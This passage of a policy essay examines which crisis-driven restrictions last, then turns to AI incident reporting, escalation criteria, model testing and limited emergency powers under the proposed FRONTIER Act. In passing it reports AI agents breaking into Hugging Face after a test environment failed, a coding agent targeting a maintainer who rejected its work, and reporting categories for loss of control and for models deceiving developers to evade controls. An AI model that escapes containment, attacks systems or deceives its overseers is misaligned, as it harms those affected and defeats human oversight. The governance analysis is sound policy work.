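| Wassenaar controls on hacking tools, 2013 | Spyware sales to repressive governments | About 2 years | Blunt | International list | Security researchers | Members can amend it by consensus | Members narrowed it after 4 years |
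| US chemical security programme, 2006 | September 2001 attacks | About 5 years | Targeted | Temporary statute | High-risk sites | End date, extended several times | Lapsed in 2023 |
| EU Seveso rules, 1982 | Seveso leak | About 6 years | Targeted | EU directive | Industrial sites | EU has replaced them twice | In force |
| EU explosives precursor limits, 2013 | London bombings | About 8 years | Targeted | EU regulation | Shops and private buyers | Evaluation due in 2026 | In force; EU tightened them in 2019 |
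| Communications Decency Act, 1996 | None | – | Blunt | Statute | Websites and speakers | Fast court review | Supreme Court struck down the indecency ban in 1997 |
| FOSTA, 2018 | None | – | Blunt | Statute | Platforms and sex workers | One official study | In force; a court narrowed it in 2023 |
| US encryption export controls | None | – | Blunt | Export regulations | Software companies | None | Government had relaxed most of them by 2000 |
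| India's drone ban, 2014 | None | – | Blunt | Regulator's notice | Would-be drone users | Until new rules were ready | Government replaced it in 2018 |
| Delaney Clause, 1958 | None | – | Blunt | Statute | Food and pesticide makers | None | In force, except for pesticides |

Ten of the nineteen restrictions have lasted. Rules don't seem to end because they were adopted quickly. The four fastest restrictions all ended within a month, but the next four, which took between 16 days and 12 weeks to adopt, are still in force. The four fastest were orders that officials issued under existing powers to deal with one emergency, and they were as easy to withdraw as to issue.

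### Seven possible explanations

Seven of the eight targeted rules have lasted, compared with three of the eleven blunt ones. The chemical security programme is the one targeted rule that failed. The gap between targeted and blunt rules is partly a matter of definition, because a rule counts as repealed if a government replaces it with something much narrower, which can only happen to a broad rule. The four emergency orders also make blunt rules look more fragile than they are. Without them, three of seven blunt rules have lasted. The register cost its users $5 and took a few minutes, and the Delaney Clause kept gaining exceptions.

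Having an agency that can enforce and amend a rule makes the rule easier to adapt, as the FDA showed with medicine packaging. The EU likewise lowered its ammonium nitrate thresholds after the Toulouse explosion. But this ability does not ensure that a rule lasts. The Commerce Department could revise the encryption controls, and it used that power to remove most of them. The chemical security programme had about a hundred inspectors, but it could not extend its own authorisation and lapsed. India's drone ban lasted four years even though the regulator could not enforce it.

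Rules with organised opponents seem more likely to be repealed, but there are exceptions. Software companies helped to undo the encryption controls and the first Wassenaar text, and more than a hundred security leaders objected to the order against Anthropic. FOSTA also fits, since sex workers had little influence in Congress and the law remains in force. Chemical companies, however, are as organised as any industry and supported several of the rules that bind them. Drone hobbyists won an exemption from Congress in 2012 but could not keep it, while Grok's users in Indonesia had no lobby and got the chatbot back in three weeks. Organisation seems to matter mainly when a rule keeps burdening a group more than fighting it would.

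Only one of the nine repealed rules, the Communications Decency Act's indecency ban, ended because a court found that it violated constitutional rights. FOSTA also touches speech, but survived because judges read it narrowly. The encryption lawsuits mattered mainly as a threat. After the drone register lost in court, Congress could supply the missing authority, but it cannot undo a constitutional defeat that way.

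Foreign substitutes weaken almost any rule, but they don't always end it. Foreign encryption products badly weakened the American controls because American companies were losing sales to them and complained. After FOSTA, advertising sites moved their servers to Europe, but the law stayed, and no powerful American company was losing business to those sites. Substitutes therefore seem to work through the organised users discussed earlier. Testing the two conditions separately would require a case in which foreign rivals took an industry's customers and the industry did not complain.

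Repeated incidents have kept several chemical rules in force. Further poisonings led the FDA to tighten its packaging rule, and attacks in Paris and Brussels led the EU to tighten its limits on explosives precursors. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists repeated crises among the factors that separate significant reform from cosmetic reform, because they add pressure and give people time to refine their ideas. Yet Sri Lanka blocked social media repeatedly, and each block ended within days. American mass shootings have been far more frequent than any of these events but have done little to tighten gun laws. Repetition probably helps most where a regulator already has a list or a standard to amend.

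Legal form separates lasting rules from repealed ones more clearly than anything except breadth. Seven of the nine rules that legislatures passed, counting the EU's, have lasted, compared with three of the ten orders, regulations and lists. An official can withdraw an order with a signature, but repealing a statute takes a majority and usually much more time. Of the nine rules that did not last, governments withdrew or narrowed six, two expired, a court struck down one, and legislatures repealed none. However, legislatures may choose to act on dangers they expect to persist, in which case legal form would be a sign that a rule will last but not the cause. The medicine packaging rule, an ordinary agency regulation, has lasted longer than most statutes in the table.

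### What nineteen cases cannot settle

The conditions tend to occur together. The lasting chemical rules, for example, have thresholds, inspectors, companies that have already paid to comply, and physical goods that are hard to move. If each of the seven conditions were either present or absent, there would be 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations. Nineteen cases can cover only a small fraction of these, too few to calculate each condition's separate effect.

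These nineteen cases are also not a fair sample. They all attracted lawsuits, official reviews or press coverage, so they probably include too few rules that work without drawing attention. Knowing how a case ended may also make someone quicker to call the rule blunt. The most serious gap is that a table of rules leaves out alarming events that led to no rule, so it cannot show how often such events lead to restrictions. The mass-shooting research avoided this problem by starting from a list of shootings.

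Larger comparative projects have the same difficulty. *Policy Shock*, by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), they acknowledge that they studied cases where some regulatory change typically followed, because they wanted to know how it happened. They also point to major events that changed little, perhaps including Hurricane Katrina, and to reforms that followed no crisis, such as the American acid rain programme of 1990. In the earlier presentation, Balleisen noted that the whole process often takes a decade or more, and by that measure the AI restrictions of 2026 are still at an early stage.

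### How often laws die

Political scientists have followed much larger numbers of laws using *survival analysis*, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. It estimates the risk, in each period, that a law still in force will end.

LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* describes Jordan Ragusa's study of repeals among landmark American laws from 1951 to 2006. The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after a law passed and then fell steadily. One plausible reason for the initial rise is that politicians need time to learn how a law works before they are willing to undo it. Divided government reduced the risk by 25%, and the risk was 20% lower if the party that had passed the law still held at least one chamber. If the two effects multiply, as they normally do in this kind of model, a law with both advantages faces 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%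 of the risk of a law with neither.

Ragusa counted a law as repealed if it lost even one provision, so repeal looks much more common in his data than most people would expect. He estimated that if Republicans won only the House, the next Congress would have a 52% chance of repealing some part of the 2010 health care law. He stressed that the figure was high largely because the law was huge, with perhaps 1,300 provisions. Republicans won the House, and in 2011 Congress repealed a tax-reporting requirement in the law. In 2017, Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House but failed to repeal the bulk of the law.

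Whole programmes are ended less often. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell traced federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003, according to a Niskanen Center interview that summarises their research. In its first ten years, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance each year of being transformed or ended, and about a 1% chance of being ended outright. At those rates, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would be substantially changed or ended within a decade. About 15% were ended within twenty years, compared with the 18% that a constant rate of 1% a year would give, so the risk probably fell slightly as programmes aged.

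Party politics explains much of the timing of repeals. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, by Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, examines 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. Their summary of the work, *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), reports that repeals cluster when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority. The two conditions reinforce each other. According to the model, a one-standard-deviation rise in Republican unity would have raised the probability of repeal by 208% when the party took over Congress in 1995. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, more unity made no difference. Tax laws and wartime laws were especially likely to be repealed.

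Researchers disagree about whether compromise makes a law last. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, united ones. Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government were more durable, although this showed only over a long enough period. Part of the explanation may be that Maltzman and Shipan measured amendment and Ragusa measured repeal. A bipartisan compromise could easily need frequent amendment while keeping enough support in both parties to avoid repeal.

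These findings apply to only five of the nineteen rules, because the rest are foreign or are not statutes. None of the five ended because of a change of party. Where they were weakened or ended, the cause was a court, an expiry date or a bipartisan reform. Restrictions that follow an alarming event often have support in both parties, so the partisan swings that lead to the repeal of tax laws may matter less to them.

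In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik argued that a reform lasts when it changes the politics around it, by weakening the groups that defended the old arrangement and giving others a reason to invest in the new one. Airline deregulation lasted because the industry rebuilt itself around competition, whereas Congress gradually undid the simpler tax code of 1986 by adding new exemptions. Patashnik (2020), in *Repeal-Proofing the Biden Administration*, urged Democrats to design laws with their durability in mind as well as their passage.

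His argument accounts for the Seveso rules, under which thousands of companies have trained staff and organised their sites to comply. It also fits the encryption controls, which gave no company a reason to want them. But many companies had invested in the chemical security programme and still could not save it, because a law that needs a new vote to continue can lapse even when it has supporters.

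### A lasting rule can still be a bad one

FOSTA and the Delaney Clause have both lasted despite serious faults. A rule's survival shows who can block changes to it, not whether it works.

Congress can also be slow to change flawed rules. According to *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (Romano, 2014), Congress took decades to repeal the Glass-Steagall Act's separation of commercial and investment banking, despite substantial agreement among experts about its problems. Modest changes to a 1977 law against bribery took eleven years. Good rules can be short-lived too. Denmark's five-day drone ban was sensible, but it would have become less so with each week after the summit. The chemical security programme probably deserved to continue.

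### Should laws made in a crisis expire?

Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks they should. She writes about American financial regulation, chiefly the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she describes a pattern she considers almost unbreakable, in which Congress regulates finance in a crisis, when it knows least about what went wrong, and adopts ready-made proposals that often fit the problem badly. The inevitable mistakes are then very hard to correct.

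Romano's best example is a requirement for auditors to check companies' internal controls. Congress copied it into Sarbanes-Oxley from a 1991 banking law, and she complains that nobody analysed what it would cost other companies, large and small. Congress exempted the smallest companies eight years later, in another Act.

She proposes that such laws should end after five or six years unless Congress renews them. She thinks an end date alone is not enough, because busy legislators might renew a law without reviewing it. The original law would also have to set the criteria for judging it, and a panel of independent experts with its own budget would apply them. If committees ignored the panel's recommendation to keep, amend or repeal the law, the full House and Senate would automatically vote on it.

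In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), John Coffee of Columbia Law School argues that a crisis is the only chance to pass a good law. The financial industry usually beats ordinary investors, who are numerous, scattered and badly organised. A crash briefly reverses this because an ambitious politician can then take on the work of rallying them. Once the alarm fades, regulators water down the rules and enforce them half-heartedly, and legislators eventually weaken the law itself. Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He argues that an expiry date would put the law up for renewal just when the industry had regained its advantage. He adds that agencies usually remove a crisis law's flaws fairly quickly, and that Romano, who criticises Congress for legislating without evidence, has no evidence that expiry dates work.

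Romano's reply on the evidence is only partly convincing. Thirty-five American states passed laws in the late 1970s that made agencies justify their existence, and she reports that reviewers found these laws successful on balance. But she concedes that the research is limited and mostly qualitative, and several states gave up the reviews because they took too much time. Her reply on the politics is stronger. She points out that trade unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby all year round, and that businesses often disagree with one another. A public review would also be harder for one industry to control than an agency's technical decisions.

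She also accuses Coffee of contradicting himself, since an agency that the industry dominates would not be correcting a law's flaws in the public interest. But both halves of his account can be true, because an agency under pressure from an industry will remove whatever the industry dislikes, which is likely to include some foolish rules and some valuable ones. The disagreement is then about what share of the removed rules were foolish.

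The chemical security programme is an awkward case for both Coffee and Romano. Coffee expects industry to exploit an expiry date, but here the industry asked for renewal. One senator's objection ended the programme, without the reassessment in light of new evidence that Romano would have wanted. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, had already rejected expiry dates because a minority could use them to destroy a programme that most members supported. He proposed that programmes should continue unless Congress voted to change them. Romano would instead limit debate on renewals so that a minority cannot block them. Her full scheme would probably have saved the chemical programme, but Congress adopted only the expiry date.

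Other legal scholars disagree about temporary laws. Gersen emphasises that they let legislators learn before committing, and Adler and Walker (2020) argue that regular renewal would strengthen the partnership between Congress and the agencies. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, contends that temporary laws do not deliver their promised benefits and harm the political process.

The argument for end dates may be weaker outside finance. Romano dismisses the worry that an end date would disrupt business planning because financial products change quickly, but she contrasts them with slower projects, such as developing new drugs. A chemical plant deciding whether to build a fence is more like a drug developer than a financial firm. An end date is most valuable when the people burdened by a rule cannot organise, as with FOSTA, because nothing else will force legislators to look again. Yet Congress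 is least likely to add one to such a law. In Romano's view, legislators dislike giving a future Congress control over their work, and leaders with a large majority have no need to offer a concession. Some provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act had an end date because enough members of both parties were uneasy about the law.

### Why some disasters lead to treaties

Treaties are among the hardest rules to undo, and governments seldom agree on one quickly. But after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and the other on helping them respond.

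The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to no treaty, although about 140,000 people fled. It released very little radiation, and the United States could fix the failures it exposed by itself. Fallout from Chernobyl, by contrast, crossed much of Europe, and workers at a Swedish power station detected it before Moscow admitted anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had the Soviet Union as a member, experts whom both sides trusted, and lawyers who could draft a treaty. After Three Mile Island, the American industry set up a body to inspect plants and compare their performance, which became the model for a worldwide association after Chernobyl.

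The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding action plan. This might suggest that governments accept binding rules only when harm crosses borders on a large scale. It might also mean that governments had less left to agree on, since the conventions on warning and assistance already existed.

The ozone treaty depended even more on preparation. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, but the industry resisted regulation for a decade. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 made the danger vivid. By then a United Nations body had laid the diplomatic groundwork, and the chemical company DuPont had profitable alternatives to sell, so it had little reason left to object. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Covid-19 killed far more people than either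 nuclear accident, but countries distrusted one another and argued over where the virus had come from. The resulting pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

These cases were also famous before anyone compared them, and each had several advantages or handicaps at once. As in the national cases, the severity of an event mattered less than what already existed when it happened. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. Governments might also struggle to establish who was responsible for an AI disaster. The Hugging Face break-in was easy to trace because OpenAI identified its own agent, but a government or company with more to hide might not disclose this.

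## What to put in place before, during and after an AI incident

Many AI safety measures depend on earlier ones, just as the Chernobyl conventions depended on an agency that already existed. Officials can't limit an emergency order to one function of a model unless somebody has tested the model, and testers won't know where to look unless companies report what goes wrong. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reads OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law as a series of steps with prerequisites that the company didn't state. For example, a rule that models must pass government tests before release binds companies only as far as CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, has the capacity to run the tests.

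| When | Measure | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Mandatory reporting | A definition that staff can apply within hours | Companies wait for proof of harm, or keep quiet for fear of a ban |
| Before | Staff who can test models | Access to models, and a rule linking findings to decisions | Officials act without asking them |
| Before | A scale of severity | Agreed categories of harm and shared data | Many small harms never count as one large one |
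| Before | An emergency power | Stated grounds, limited scope, an appeal and an end date | Officials renew it out of habit or use another law |
| First days | A provisional measure on one model or function, with published reasons | Someone who knows which function to restrict | Nobody can aim it, so it covers everything |
| Following months | An independent inquiry | Access to the model, records and staff | An agency investigates its own approvals |
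| Following months | Revised rules or a statute | The inquiry's findings | The temporary measure ends, or becomes permanent, before the findings arrive |

### What companies should report

A developer may see a customer ask its model for help with a pathogen but not what the customer does next, while a hospital may see the patients but not the conversation. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this "detection asymmetry". Developers usually see a danger first and have the least incentive to report it, so the paper favours compulsory reporting.

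A reporting law has to define which events are reportable, and many definitions cover only events that have already caused harm. According to Gomez and colleagues, the theft of a model's weights is reportable under California's SB 53 only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

The FRONTIER Act would not wait for that. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, unveiled the bill on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. They had published a draft weeks earlier, so the bill was not a response to the break-in. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists four kinds of event that developers would have to report:

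- Someone steals a model's weights or gets unauthorised access to them.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a designed evaluation, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only a catastrophe has to involve harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, notes that companies would have 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in the earlier draft.

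The July bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because its exception for evaluations seems to apply only to deception, not to loss of control. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, exempts all structured testing. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a definition of an AI incident that does not require legislators to foresee every kind of event. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in the document would count as an incident. Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help someone without hacking expertise to attack the power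 grid, and then finds the model coaching such a person through an attack on a substation. The company would have to tell the government within 24 hours, whether or not the attack caused a power cut.

Nuclear operators already report events like this. In 2024, a Connecticut utility told its regulator that a secondary containment facility had been out of service for eight hours, although there was no sign that the reactor would melt down.

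Ortega's scheme gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible, since a company that makes few claims has few incidents to report. He suggests that a government body could review each case and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But a claim that broad brings back much of the vagueness he wanted to remove. He also limits the scheme to publicly released systems, so it might not have covered a break-in that began in an internal test.

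How well a reporting duty works also depends on what companies expect to happen after they report. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a developer that discovered dangerous biological abilities in its next model might now hesitate to approach the government, after seeing what happened to Anthropic in June. If they are right, an unlimited emergency power makes officials less likely to hear about emergencies, so one reason to limit the power is to encourage honest reports.

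Employees could report what their managers would rather hide, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* notes that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Adding a reporting channel would cost little. Reporting can also win support from people who are wary of stronger powers. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports that the chief executive of Hugging Face called for mandatory public reports of attacks by AI agents but stopped short of supporting the kill switch bill.

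### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Once reports arrive, somebody has to decide which ones matter. Gomez and colleagues tested whether written criteria can be used to do this. They started with 27 features drawn from AI rules and from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight criteria in a flowchart.

An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident is within scope. Three kinds of event trigger immediate escalation, even without harm: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of an AI system. The assessor then checks whether the incident shares a cause with recent ones and, if so, judges them together. The remaining criteria cover the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. Finally, the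 assessor escalates the incident for international coordination, issues an alert so that governments share information, or discards the incident.

The team applied the flowchart to ten incidents, asking which step would have triggered a response to each and on what evidence at the time. It then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change.

| Result | Incidents |
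|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese state hackers' use of Claude Code; sexualised images made with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian websites that planted false claims in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed role for AI; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

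The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as the hacking campaign. The harder cases exposed four weaknesses that the paper also finds in existing laws. For example, the laws often require confirmed harm, as California's do for stolen weights, and they tend to assess incidents one at a time. The July FRONTIER Act also has this second gap, since it defines a catastrophic risk by the damage done "in a single incident". At the peak, people were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour with Grok. Each might score 2 or 3 on a scale where 4 is severe and 5 is catastrophic, but together they scored 4 or 5. EU rules for the financial sector already make firms add up computer failures that share a cause.

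Some thresholds are also hard to apply. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether it has infringed an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, is clear, but it would not cover a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 people.

The last weakness concerns continuous harm. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered by any such harm would always be in effect. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alert when losses exceed a set tolerance. If a regulator set the tolerance at a fifth above the baseline, a rise from 0.07% to 0.09% would trigger a report, but growth in the number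 of users alone would not. Companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on overlapping but different kinds of harm, and nobody can yet combine them.

Ten walkthroughs cannot show how often the criteria would give the right answer. The same team designed the flowchart and judged its results, and it accepts that other assessors might have decided differently. The paper reports that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of harm, yet both passed a step that requires level 4 because the assessors weighed the whole pattern. That result seems to have depended on judgement, and another team might have weighed the pattern differently.

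The flowchart sensibly leaves out intent, because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours. A health ministry, for example, has to know about an outbreak before it knows whether someone released the germ on purpose. Misuse and accidents need different remedies, but officials can wait to consider intent until they choose a remedy.

### Who tests the models

Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to begin with voluntary reviews of new models and to expand its work, especially on open models. When a company keeps control of its model, testers can rely partly on its safeguards. Once the company publishes the weights, attackers can remove those safeguards, so testers have to assume they will fail. If no tests that make this assumption exist when a worrying open model appears, officials may see a ban as the only safe choice. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also expect intelligence agencies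 or the military to take over if civilian agencies can't respond. Those agencies know their own fields well, but they favour secrecy and central control, and outsiders would have little chance to challenge their findings.

The July FRONTIER Act would give much of the testing to private auditors. Developers with revenue above $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. An auditor that found a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. Such a rule would have been useful in June, when CAISI existed but Commerce did not have to consult it first.

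Auditors whom a company chooses and pays have a reason to please it. The bill's main defence is an annual report by the Government Accountability Office on whether they remain independent, which could identify a loss of independence but would not correct it. A more immediate problem, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, is that no independent private market for this work exists yet, so the government must do the checking first, hand it over gradually if a healthy market develops, and keep the authority to step in if private auditors fail.

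The order also matters for state laws. The July bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It mainly targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill would give the under secretary 180 days to write three sets of federal rules, but a deadline doesn't guarantee that rules will arrive on time. Homeland Security still has not issued a fertiliser rule that was due in 2008. If the state duties ended before the federal rules were ready, companies could face weaker oversight in between. In a press release, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, welcomed the July text for pre-empting less than the first draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any pre-emption to be narrow and conditional.

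Trahan has since gone further, outlining a version that would let states exceed the federal standard. She released a summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

### An emergency power with limits

The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and expire after 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. If a final order began as the provisional one ended, the government could restrict a model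 for 135 days before it needed a fresh finding to renew the final order.

Each order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. The June order against Anthropic gave no reasons or end date, and the company had no hearing.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk would probably have changed the argument in June as well. It covers a model's help with cyber weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available", so what matters is how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. This favoured Anthropic, which had found that rival models spotted the same flaws and could have used that finding as a defence, although lawyers might have argued over whether help from a rival's paid product is publicly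 available.

The limits have gaps. Trahan's office describes the power as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but a secretary could avoid the hearing by citing another ground. In June, Commerce relied on export law. Only the developer could ask for a hearing, so customers like those who lost access in June would still have no say.

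The word "imminent" also excludes slow dangers. A government that waited until a biological threat was imminent could restrict the model but would have no time to build defences. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend starting now to screen orders for synthetic DNA and watch for new pathogens, which would be useful whichever model turned out to be dangerous.

Whatever else changes before a vote, the end dates and the secretary's duty to justify an order are the terms most worth keeping.

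### The first days

An official with a report, a severity score and a tester's opinion can choose something narrower than a shutdown. The government could restrict one function, limit a model to approved customers, or make the company tighten its filters while the wider service continues. The company has to cooperate, since usually only its engineers can separate one function from the rest. If officials and companies agreed on a list of such options in advance, officials would not have to devise them during an incident.

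Some emergencies justify a broad first step. Ortega cites the Federal Aviation Administration's decision on 11 September 2001 to close American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. Nobody knew which other aircraft might have been hijacked, so no narrower measure was available. Officials would be in a similar position if an AI agent were spreading through companies' computers and nobody knew which model was running it. They could start with a broad order, provided they narrowed it as soon as they identified the model.

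When officials publish their reasons, outsiders can check whether the measure fits the danger, as security specialists tried to do in June with little information. Officials can fairly object that describing a flaw may teach people to exploit it. They can still publish the legal basis, the kind of harm they fear and the conditions for lifting the order, and give the technical details to the company and the court. The July bill would send every order to Congress, but Trahan's office doesn't list a duty to publish them.

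A provisional measure may have no effect on a model whose weights are already public. The government could order American hosting companies to remove the files, but people abroad would keep their copies, so most of the useful work on open models has to happen before release.

### The inquiry and what follows it

After the immediate danger has passed, Ortega would let a government agency investigate the cause. The agency could demand documents, test the model extensively and get some access to its inner workings. It could then order every relevant developer, not only the one involved, to change its security and safety procedures.

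Nuclear power offers a precedent for both the method and the pace. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to begin researching fire safety, and it issued new rules in 1980. After Three Mile Island, the commission stationed at least two of its own staff at every plant. An AI inquiry that took as long would outlast any emergency order under the July bill by years. Officials would need an interim rule to cover those years, but they would be tempted to keep renewing the order instead.

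A weak point in Ortega's plan is that the investigator may not be independent. American aviation separates the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, from the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes the rules. Ortega would give both jobs to one agency, which might also have reviewed the developer's national security case before release. If it had, it would have an interest in finding that its own review was sound. The July bill would require twice-yearly reports to Congress on the use of the emergency power, but no inquiry into the event that prompted an order.

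An inquiry may not be able to find out why an AI misbehaved. The website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the most advanced AI development, makes this case by comparison with the Apollo programme. Its page *Will there be warning shots?* argues that engineers understood every part of Apollo 1 and could trace the probable cause of the fire that killed its crew to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. When an AI behaves badly, by contrast, the company retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without learning exactly what went wrong inside it. Ortega accepts that no existing tool can reliably explain why a model did something.

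An inquiry would still be useful despite this limit. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could establish who lowered the guardrails, how the isolated test environment failed and why nobody noticed for so long, and recommend changes to address each problem. But they might be unable to explain why the models attacked, and therefore to predict whether the next model would do the same.

### What preparation is worth

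An invented example shows when preparing pays. In any year there is a chance *p* of an AI crisis, and an unprepared government responds with a blunt restriction that costs society 100. Preparation costs 10 a year, whether or not there is a crisis, and cuts the cost of the response to 20. The expected yearly costs are

without preparation: 100*p*

with preparation: 10 + 20*p*

The two are equal when 80*p* = 10, so *p* = 0.125, or one crisis every eight years.

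| Yearly chance of a crisis | Expected cost without preparation | Expected cost with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.125 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 |

Preparation might also fail, for example if officials ignored their own testers. At *p* = 0.3, preparation has to work in at least 42% of crises to be worth doing.

Officials might also overuse a ready-made power because it is easier to invoke. If they use it on false alarms but keep those uses narrow, each one causes a loss of 20, and at *p* = 0.3, 0.7 false alarms a year would wipe out the benefit. That is more than twice the number of real crises. If they stretch the power into a blunt restriction each time, one false alarm every seven years is enough. The scope of the power therefore matters much more than how often officials use it. The yearly loss from staying prepared could also grow. If a testing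 office turned into a licensing system that caused society a loss of more than 24 a year, the unprepared government would be better off.

The example counts the cost of responding but not the damage from the incident itself, which is a serious omission if that damage could be catastrophic. A targeted response saves 80 compared with a blunt one. If the damage could reach 1,000,000, the blunt response is better when it makes catastrophe less likely than the targeted one does by more than 80 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 12,500. Nobody can estimate the risks of AI that precisely. Preparation may still be worthwhile for an official who plans to shut everything down, because testers can tell the official sooner that a shutdown is needed. At *p* = 0.3, preparation would break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe in each crisis by 1 in 30,000.

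If the harm has no upper limit, any reduction in the risk, however small, justifies any sacrifice. The arithmetic then can't be used to choose between policies, because people can claim a small reduction for opposite ones, such as halting AI development and racing to build safe AI before a careless rival builds a dangerous one.

### Acting early, waiting or halting

People who disagree about preparation often disagree about one of these numbers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect further crises, so they want staff and procedures in place now. They argue that opponents of regulation should also want "surgical interventions" ready, because the argument for leaving companies alone will not always win in a real emergency.

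In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for "heavy-handed" rules in the new Congress and hopes that the need to survive a presidential veto will produce something lighter. A sceptic could reasonably fear that preparing for incidents will itself grow into the heavy regulation it was meant to avoid. After the Mythos scare, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett called for developers to prove models safe before release, much as drug companies do.

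The July FRONTIER Act partly guards against this kind of growth. The under secretary could raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law, but Trahan's office mentions no power to lower them. Officials could therefore exempt companies from the rules but not extend the rules to smaller ones. The drawback is that the law might not cover a small company with a cheap, dangerous model until Congress acted.

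Others would rather wait until harms are clear. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* sets out both sides. Rules that respond to actual harm let a society learn and adjust, while preventive rules require people to predict the harm and may cover too much, especially with a technology that has so many uses. But waiting puts the burden on victims, who may be unable to afford a lawyer, and it works badly when harm is fast or irreversible. Building an office or agreeing on a scale also takes time, so a government that starts after a disaster will not have them for that disaster. Reporting rules are a good compromise because they produce the evidence that people who prefer to wait want to see.

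Yudkowsky and Soares reject waiting for the opposite reason. They think a superintelligence would defeat humanity before anyone could respond, so any disaster that leaves time to react will come from a weaker system. AI companies could then blame the people who misused it, or say that the solution is a smarter model. They note that the world did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after Covid-19, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. They want governments to halt frontier development now, and do not seek a milder response to a crisis.

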